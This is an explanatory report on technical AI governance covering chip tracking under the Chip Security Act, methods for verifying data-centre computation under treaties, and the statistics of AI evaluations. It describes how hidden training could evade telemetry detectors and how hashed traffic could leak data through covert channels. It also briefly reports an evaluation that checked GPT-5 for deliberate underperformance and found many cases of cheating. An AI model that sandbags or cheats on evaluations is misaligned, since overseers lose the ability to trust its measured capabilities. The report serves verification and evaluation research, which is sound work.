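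No country requires on-chip metering, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as the most technically ambitious proposal for monitoring. A metering device added to existing chips would be available sooner than a redesigned chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the add-on device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

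### The Chip Security Act

Congress took up the simplest of these mechanisms. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed chips as a scientist, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for keeping unlicensed chips from starting up. In May that year Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Foster joined Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and others in sponsoring the House version. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that tracking is appealing because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has very few resources for following chips through intermediaries in many countries.

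The technical requirement loosened as the bill developed. In an August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025), every covered chip needed a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a different version for the annual defence bill in June 2026. It requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and the Commerce Department can choose among several kinds:

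- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by an American or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all its chips;
- timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Audits and company statements need no new function in the chip. Huizenga's text also does not direct the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or functions that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. The requirements therefore no longer include Foster's idea of chips that would not start without a licence. The rules would cover exported data-centre chips but not chips inside the United States.

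The department would have 210 days to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It could then keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Within two years it would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including the cost of circumventing each one at scale, and it could require them up to two years after that.

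In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objected to both the audits and the deadlines. Rehman pointed out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 called for "periodic" inspections but not for random or short-notice ones, so an owner could prepare for a visit. The June text has the same wording. The department could still order surprise visits, but the definition doesn't require them.

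By July 2026, the Senate's defence bill was due to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and congressional leaders expected to release the whole package within days. The Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the June text.

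### Nvidia's position

The chip industry publicly opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that nobody could get this proof without deploying the technology. It added that Nvidia itself had described software-based location checks as technically feasible to develop, and that the chips already send out data on temperature and power consumption.

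In November Foster said that Nvidia's engineers had been more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, gives their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

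Nvidia's next step made Foster's account more believable. Its monitoring software was optional when introduced in 2025. On 30 November 2026, three days before chief executive Jensen Huang faced a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

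The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, a modest number compared with the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia operates in its own cloud. The software can show that a chip has disappeared from a registered data centre. It is much less likely to find a chip that a smuggler diverted before anyone installed the software, so Nvidia still needs to visit customers' sites, which it plans to keep doing.

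### Surveillance, back doors and sovereignty

A register of chips and their users would give the US government a detailed view of computing abroad. Supporters can answer that the timing check reveals little more than the country a chip is in, and that Huizenga's text excludes consumer chips and directs the department to prioritize confidentiality when it develops stronger mechanisms. This is a good defense of the timing check but is less reassuring about the register, which would name the user of every exported chip.

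The back-door objection is that any function that lets an outsider control a chip may also let an attacker control it. Nvidia says its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and postponed more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. These safeguards work for location checks because the server only needs an answer from the chip. A usage limit cannot avoid the objection this way because it is meant to let a licensing authority stop the chip. Engineers could make that power harder to abuse, for example by requiring several parties to agree, but they could not remove it.

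Foreign buyers have a further reason to object, because the United States would monitor equipment they own in their own countries while exempting chips at home. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China opposed adding the three export bills to the defence bill.

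American supporters answer that buyers accept the condition in return for the chips. Under Huizenga's text, the department would also consider whether it could relax export rules as an incentive for countries to buy chips with security mechanisms. This might persuade a data-centre owner in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates who wants more chips, but it offers little to China, the main target of the export controls.

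The same difficulty affects more cooperative plans. O'Gara's group suggests that location checks could eventually support international agreements that reserve advanced chips for those who develop AI responsibly. A rival government would have to trust reports from chips whose keys and firmware come from an American company subject to American law, so it might prefer checks that do not require trusting the chip.

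### Hardware security with a new customer

Nearly every part of these mechanisms comes from an older field. Cryptographers developed digital signatures and timed challenges, and hardware security specialists developed attestation and tamper-resistant enclosures. Chip engineers built the counters to measure performance. The concepts of an approved end user, an offence of diversion and an inspection after delivery come from export-control law. Makers of game consoles and pay-television cards have also long had to protect devices from their owners. Specialists judge the parts by the standards of their own fields, such as how hard it is to extract a key. On the test of methods, all of this counts against calling the work a creole.

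No parent discipline covers the problem of deciding when to treat a silent chip as smuggled, so it may need a new approach. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 chips have been exported and one in 500 is silent on a given day because of faults or maintenance. That makes 200 silent chips. If a smuggler removes a server with eight more, the agency sees 208. If it waits a week and 95 per cent of the original 200 come back, 18 are still silent, including the eight that were smuggled. Waiting longer would make the alarm more reliable but give the smuggler more time to move the chips to another country.

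A good rule for how long to wait would let an official act on a set of replies without understanding the signatures behind them, much as Schwinger's equivalent circuits let engineers work without solving Maxwell's equations. The rule would also influence chip design, because silence would be more informative if a chip could report planned maintenance.

Huizenga's text leaves room for such a rule. Owners may have to report chips that fail a check, once they have had a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. The Commerce Department would decide how long that is and how much confidence is "significant". For now, this branch of technical AI governance is mostly hardware security applied to governance. It is most likely to develop a method of its own through the rules the department would have to write.

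## Verifying what a data centre computes

A treaty between the United States and China that capped the size of new AI models would probably still let both countries run their existing models, and the same chips can train models and run them. Satellites can show each government roughly how large the other's data centres are, but not what the chips inside are computing. Neither has much reason to trust an attestation from the other's chips, and neither will let foreign inspectors read its model weights or its users' messages.

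The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Examining the finished models would not be enough because, according to the brief, nobody can yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to verify them for another party.

### Two plans from 2025

In July 2025 two research groups published long overviews of how states could do this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party under inspection the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The verifier has to establish four things:

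- the declared models and outputs came from the computations that the prover describes;
- those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rules;
- the known data centres did no other work;
- the prover has no hidden data centres.

A prover who wants to cheat will pick whichever of these is easiest to fake, so the arrangement is only as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could cover all four points by itself. They also warn that, without much more research, people could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors, and that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their plan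 covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so smaller projects could escape it.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues start from the agreements states might want and ask which ones those states could check. They are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. The table gives their main judgements.

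| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
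| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres depends on a scheme with two main parts. The prover's data centre would contain dedicated hardware that makes cryptographic commitments to the centre's network traffic. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so the prover cannot later substitute something else. The states would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The prover would send encrypted records there, and the neutral machines would confirm that the records match the earlier commitments and run agreed tests on them. The verifier would learn only whether the work had obeyed the rules.

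Harack and colleagues think this could work "within a few years" if governments try hard. They expect hardware outside the AI chip to arrive sooner than new functions inside it, because the external hardware needs no leading-edge manufacturing and rivals could make it together in an older factory. They think it might take several months of focused work. The equipment does not exist, and their report lists the cost, difficulty and time of installing it at scale as unanswered questions.

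The political limits come mostly from secrecy. A state that shows enough to prove its compliance may also show an enemy where to attack. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the workings of his security services. Because an army might refuse to say where its AI chips are, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the army moved them to a secret place. States would also have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre and what happens to it if one of them leaves the treaty.

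### Reading power and memory

The simplest evidence of what a chip is computing is how heavily it is being used. Inference only runs data forwards through a model, while training also runs backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a passage of text uses about three times as much energy as running inference on it.

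In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used this difference to build a detector. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Once a second, the detector takes nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out of the chip. None of these readings reveals the model or its training data.

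Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, including training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of chip. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to tell training from everything else. It correctly classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second stretches, but wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. A verifier could reduce these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more real training.

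They also tested the detector against deliberate evasion. Over five rounds, they disguised training as something else, tested the detector, and retrained it on the disguises that had worked. Retraining always worked against the disguises used in it. The detector caught the hardest new disguises, made by an attacker who had studied its internal workings, between 43 and 87 per cent of the time. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, which is encouraging because large models need many chips.

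But the largest test used eight chips, and a leading model needs many thousands. The categories of training also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and then learns from their scores. This process mixes long stretches of inference with training, so an honest developer's work might resemble one of the disguises.

A more basic difficulty is that the prover owns the chips that supply the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's detector is good as long as the hardware stops the owner from altering the readings, replaying old ones or replacing the detector. Otherwise, a government could send whatever readings it liked.

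A meter outside the building would avoid some of this dependence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the load on one meter as the sum of a dominant training run and many smaller jobs, and compares it with the load when inference replaces the dominant run. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use follows a repeating pattern. The smaller training jobs have similar patterns, so the detector has to find the large run among them.

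### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connections to the outside world instead of its chips. A "Secure Gateway Device" on every such connection would record a hash, a short string calculated from the data passing through. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

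Before a packet left the data centre, the gateway would overwrite the parts of its address label where the prover could hide a message, such as the port number. The replacement values must be random, and neither side can choose them, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two. It would then hold the packet briefly and release it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message. A processor would hash the contents, and only the hash would go to the verifier.

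The prover might suspect this processor of leaking secrets, and the verifier might suspect the prover of tampering with the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues address both concerns with optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre so that each side gets a copy of the signal. The prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that they arrive unaltered. Each side supplies processors it trusts and monitors what the other's processors send, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

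The verifier later picks a hash to check, and the work behind it is run again. Suppose each packet carries one token, a word or part of a word, and each hash covers 150 packets. Two users receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens, so the first hash covers all of one answer and the first 30 tokens of the other. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover sends both prompts and the details of the run to a secure facility, which generates the answers again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match shows that the declared work produced the traffic. Grouping packets also protects the users, because if a hash covered only one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched.

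The records would be large but affordable. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with the wasteful format of 200 bytes per token, Cankaya and colleagues calculate:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

That comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. When a facility re-runs a model, small numerical differences can change a few words, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. A prover could choose those words to carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips at full output would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures,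 by comparison, would carry about 1,000 bits a day.

The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, but would not stop the computation itself. It does not limit hidden messages going in, and it assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other link, including radio. It is still a design, though its designers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

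### Running the work again

The hidden-message problem would disappear if a re-run gave exactly the same answer. Engineers have often assumed that rounding makes this impossible. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the last 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of users' requests the chip is processing together.

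In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this apparent noise is repeatable. The prover has to record the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs on widely used, unmodified inference software agreed to the last bit. The main exceptions came from routines that let several parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced these to particular ways of handling weights stored as low-precision integers.

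A verifier would not need the same kind of chip as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers at each step. In a test on one block of a small language model, it reproduced about 71 million intermediate values exactly. It failed on some very short inputs to the H100, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine that the program did not model. The result matters for rival governments, which could check work done on American chips without owning any or trusting Nvidia's certificates.

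The method has only been shown on Nvidia chips. The imitation program covers models that use all their weights for every token, while most leading models use only some of them for each token. Cankaya tested inference but not training, which relies more on the troublesome routines. A treaty that limits training could still use the method indirectly, because if verified inference accounts for nearly all of the known chips' available time, little is left for secret training.

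Other results make exact matching look less certain. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input gave different tokens. The paper attributes this to the order of operations on the chip but does not identify the routine responsible. The result is compatible with Cankaya's explanation, but it means that a prover cannot assume its own system will produce the same output again.

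Another way to deal with the problem is to accept approximate matches. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with a trusted re-run and detects almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether the provider has quietly switched to a version of the model compressed to four-bit weights. That is good enough for a customer who suspects a cheap substitute, but it leaves some room for hidden messages. A different approach is to calculate with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) got identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips, but compared its speed only with its own slower version, not with the software companies use now.

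The third is a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which the verifier can check without the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample*, a proof for one inference by Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, took about 13.9 hours to produce and 46 seconds to check. A prover could do this for a few disputed answers, but not for every request to a service that handles millions a day.

### How many records to check

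The verifier does not have to re-run everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier picks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, and the cheat goes undetected only if all *k* checks miss. With *f* = 1 per cent and *k* = 300, the chance of that is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier catches the cheat about 95 per cent of the time. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than *k*. If only one record in 1,000 is false, 300 checks catch the cheat 26 per cent of the time, and it takes 3,200 checks to reach 96 per cent.

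The formula holds only if the prover commits to the records before learning which ones the verifier will pick. The records must also cover all the work, since the verifier cannot sample work that was never recorded. Finally, the check must distinguish false records from honest ones without error. If it recognises only half of the false records, the 95 per cent chance of detection falls to 78 per cent. If honest records fail once in 1,000 times, an honest prover has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks.

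Exact matching matters because, at the mismatch rate in *Seal, Then Sample*, an honest prover would fail about 60 of the 300 checks, and an auditor could not distinguish three false records from those failures. It also limits the computation the audit needs. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 typical requests to a large model would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least ten times as many if they had to imitate another chip's rounding.

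Random checks work best against cheating on a large scale. One per cent of the work of 100,000 H100s is the work of 1,000 chips, which at the speeds used in the previous section would take a year to perform roughly an eighth of the 10²⁶ operations that set the threshold. If a state hid a single forbidden experiment among a million records, 300 checks would be very unlikely to find it.

### People who might talk

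*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is mainly about small and hidden projects. Aaron Scher, also at MIRI, starts from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an earlier draft treaty by Scher and MIRI colleagues that would stop dangerous advances but keep today's applications available. Limiting chips would not be enough to stop those advances, because better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms behind two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

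Scher lists 28 mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely to expose a secret project. A whistleblower programme needs a safe channel, protection against retaliation and a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

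Other mechanisms on the list have precedents too. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, and a member state may demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, though no state has ever done so. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and AI laboratories could have them too. Several employees from different departments could instead regularly sign a statement that no banned research is going on. Such statements would cost little but would not deter a determined cheat.

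Harack and colleagues are more sceptical of human sources when the stakes are high, because a government can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep everyone else away from inspectors. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs computing power but hardly any experts, so fewer people could talk. Whistleblower protection is easy to set up now but may become less useful as the projects become more dangerous.

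A developer could also hide the work by spreading it out. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, a developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations using less than $4 billion of hardware, arranged in groups too small to trigger monitoring. That is expensive for a company but not for a large state. Gateways and re-runs would not help a verifier who did not know where the groups were.

### What arms control can lend

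Baker and colleagues adapted their four points from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Missile treaties supplied the idea of a detailed inspection protocol, such as the roughly 500-page one for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Harack and colleagues are encouraged by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Americans and Soviets let each other's inspectors into far more sensitive places than a data centre. Someone walking past racks of chips can see the cables and cooling pipes but cannot see the model weights.

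Cryptographers supplied the commitments, the shared random numbers, and the terms "prover" and "verifier". Their concept of a "covert adversary", who cheats only when the chance of getting caught is low, fits a treaty partner fairly well. Network engineers had already built taps that record every trade on a stock exchange, and specialists in computer arithmetic had worked out how Nvidia's chips round numbers.

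The comparison with nuclear inspections fails for the computation itself. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, while a finished computation leaves no trace unless someone recorded it. The same chip can be used to run a model one day and train one the next without looking any different. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but deleting a model proves little because copies may exist elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors also had decades to improve their methods for a technology that changed slowly.

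Harack and colleagues concede that, on a pessimistic reading of the history of arms control, states have never accepted significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. States gave up biological weapons partly because they had nuclear ones. If governments come to see AI as the decisive technology, a good verification system might be necessary for a treaty but not sufficient.

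### Who is asking for verification

Much of this research began before any government had asked for it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Any such tool would need a way to tell whether the other side was keeping to the pace. The letter is good evidence of demand inside the industry because the signatories build these systems, but it did not commit their employers or the government to anything.

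The US and Chinese governments also began to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account stated that AI should always stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

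None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, an inspection or a shared data centre. An incident channel resembles the sharing of knowledge about risks, which Harack and colleagues think states can already verify reasonably well. Human control of military decisions falls under AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work. The methods in this section could therefore do little to check the most specific promise to come out of Shenzhen. The agreement they would suit best is not yet under negotiation, as far as the public accounts show.

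### A native method, or a good assembly

This work meets the test of methods better than the chip mechanisms do. Cankaya uses rounding differences as evidence, whereas systems engineers usually treat them as a nuisance and some have written software to remove them. If an operator adds an undeclared request to a batch, the rounding in the declared answers may change and reveal it. Cankaya also suggests that a treaty could require software that leaves such traces, which someone who only wanted a model to run quickly or repeatably would not ask for.

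The methods also depend on one another in a way that no one in the parent disciplines planned. Exact re-runs close the gateway's largest leak, and the gateway keeps the prover from leaving inconvenient work out of the records. Judging the combination requires estimating how large a violation a state could commit undetected, and how much it would have to reveal for the verifier to detect one. An accuracy score, a security proof or a treaty text does not provide either estimate.

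A sceptic can assign the parts of this work back to existing fields. Rahman and Tajdari's detector is ordinary machine learning, and earlier researchers used the same approach to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. Network security specialists have studied hidden messages in monitored traffic since the 1980s. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built software that gives repeatable results because this makes its own training more stable, so exact re-runs would probably have become possible without any interest in treaties. The sampling formula is standard statistics. Even the clever use of rounding doesn't always work, since Cankaya found that with long inputs the batch size sometimes made no difference to the output.

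The strongest objection to calling this work a creole is that nobody has yet combined its parts. Physicists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory developed a common way of calculating while building radar sets that had to work. Verification researchers have a detector, a design for a gateway and a program that imitates chips, but specialists can still judge each of these separately. Cankaya and colleagues propose a small demonstration with one server, one gateway and one machine for checking. It would be the first chance to find out whether running the parts together takes a skill that none of the specialists has.

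## Evaluation as a measurement science

Evaluation is further along than treaty verification, because companies and governments already act on its results. For years, machine learning researchers used tests mainly to rank models, so an error of a few percentage points could at worst put the wrong model first. Now a score can determine what a company has to do next. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. The code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act asks that the evaluations required by the Act have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which are standards that experimental scientists apply to each other's studies.

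The new purpose also changes how to run a test. A fair ranking needs equal conditions for every model, whereas a regulator worried about misuse wants to know the most a model can do with good tools and plenty of time. A low score could mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers set it up badly, or that it held back. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) therefore uses a small set of practice tasks to adjust the software around each new model before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

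Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR also looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, a check rarely made when models are only being ranked. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning made deliberate underperformance look unlikely but exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

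### How far off a score may be

The simplest improvement to a test score is an error margin, which comes from statistics. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives a margin of about 10 points on either side of the score. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can answer half of all such questions. A score of 45 out of 100 would not establish that a model falls below this threshold, because the interval runs from about 35 to 55 per cent. Testers would need about 9,600 questions to reduce the margin to one point.

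The formula assumes that the answers to different questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one passage or one piece of software, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the margin grows from 10 points to 17. If the answers in each group were always all right or all wrong, the test would give only as much information as 20 independent questions, and the margin would be 22 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that correcting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests.

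Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question. This matters when a regulator asks whether a new model is more capable than one already on the market. Suppose model A answers 53 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 47. If the testers treat the scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the six-point difference is about 14 points. But if the models agree on 90 questions, with A alone right on eight and B alone right on two, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to about six points, and the same data come close to showing a real difference.

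Survey statisticians have used all of this for decades. Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt it, probably because rankings attracted attention even without a margin of error.

### What a score measures

A test can give precise scores and still measure the wrong property. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the concept in 1955 for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in AI models are also impossible to observe directly.

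*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines how well AI benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. For each one, they recorded the property it was meant to measure, how its makers chose tasks and scored answers, and what evidence supported their conclusions. Definitions of these properties were often missing, vague or contested, and only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models.

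If a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics contest that bans calculators, the numbers will have been chosen to be easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on those questions and still fail on the same mathematics with larger numbers, so the score would be a poor guide to mathematical ability in general. A test of whether a model is dangerous can go wrong in the same way if its designers picked questions because they were easy to mark.

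Many researchers know about the problem. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Six interviewees, three of whom did technical work, raised construct validity as a weakness of computational methods. One said that people were obsessed with a single metric and called a scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Interviewees volunteered and were probably more interested than most in research on human subjects, so the complaint may be less common in the field at large. In the survey, technical researchers tended to value such research less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines, which is a poor sign for a hybrid field that needs psychologists' methods.

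### Using human time as a ruler

METR's best-known method borrows from studies of human performance. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It defines a task's difficulty as the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the difficulty is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

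An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. With *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be 30 minutes.

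The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

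The method quickly became influential. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But METR had few long tasks, and the short ones soon became too easy for models. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most for the estimate, so a company could raise its model's horizon considerably by training on similar problems and getting one or two more right.

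In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Within weeks the larger suite was inadequate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

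METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can redo the analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focused on the times people took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, unless the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

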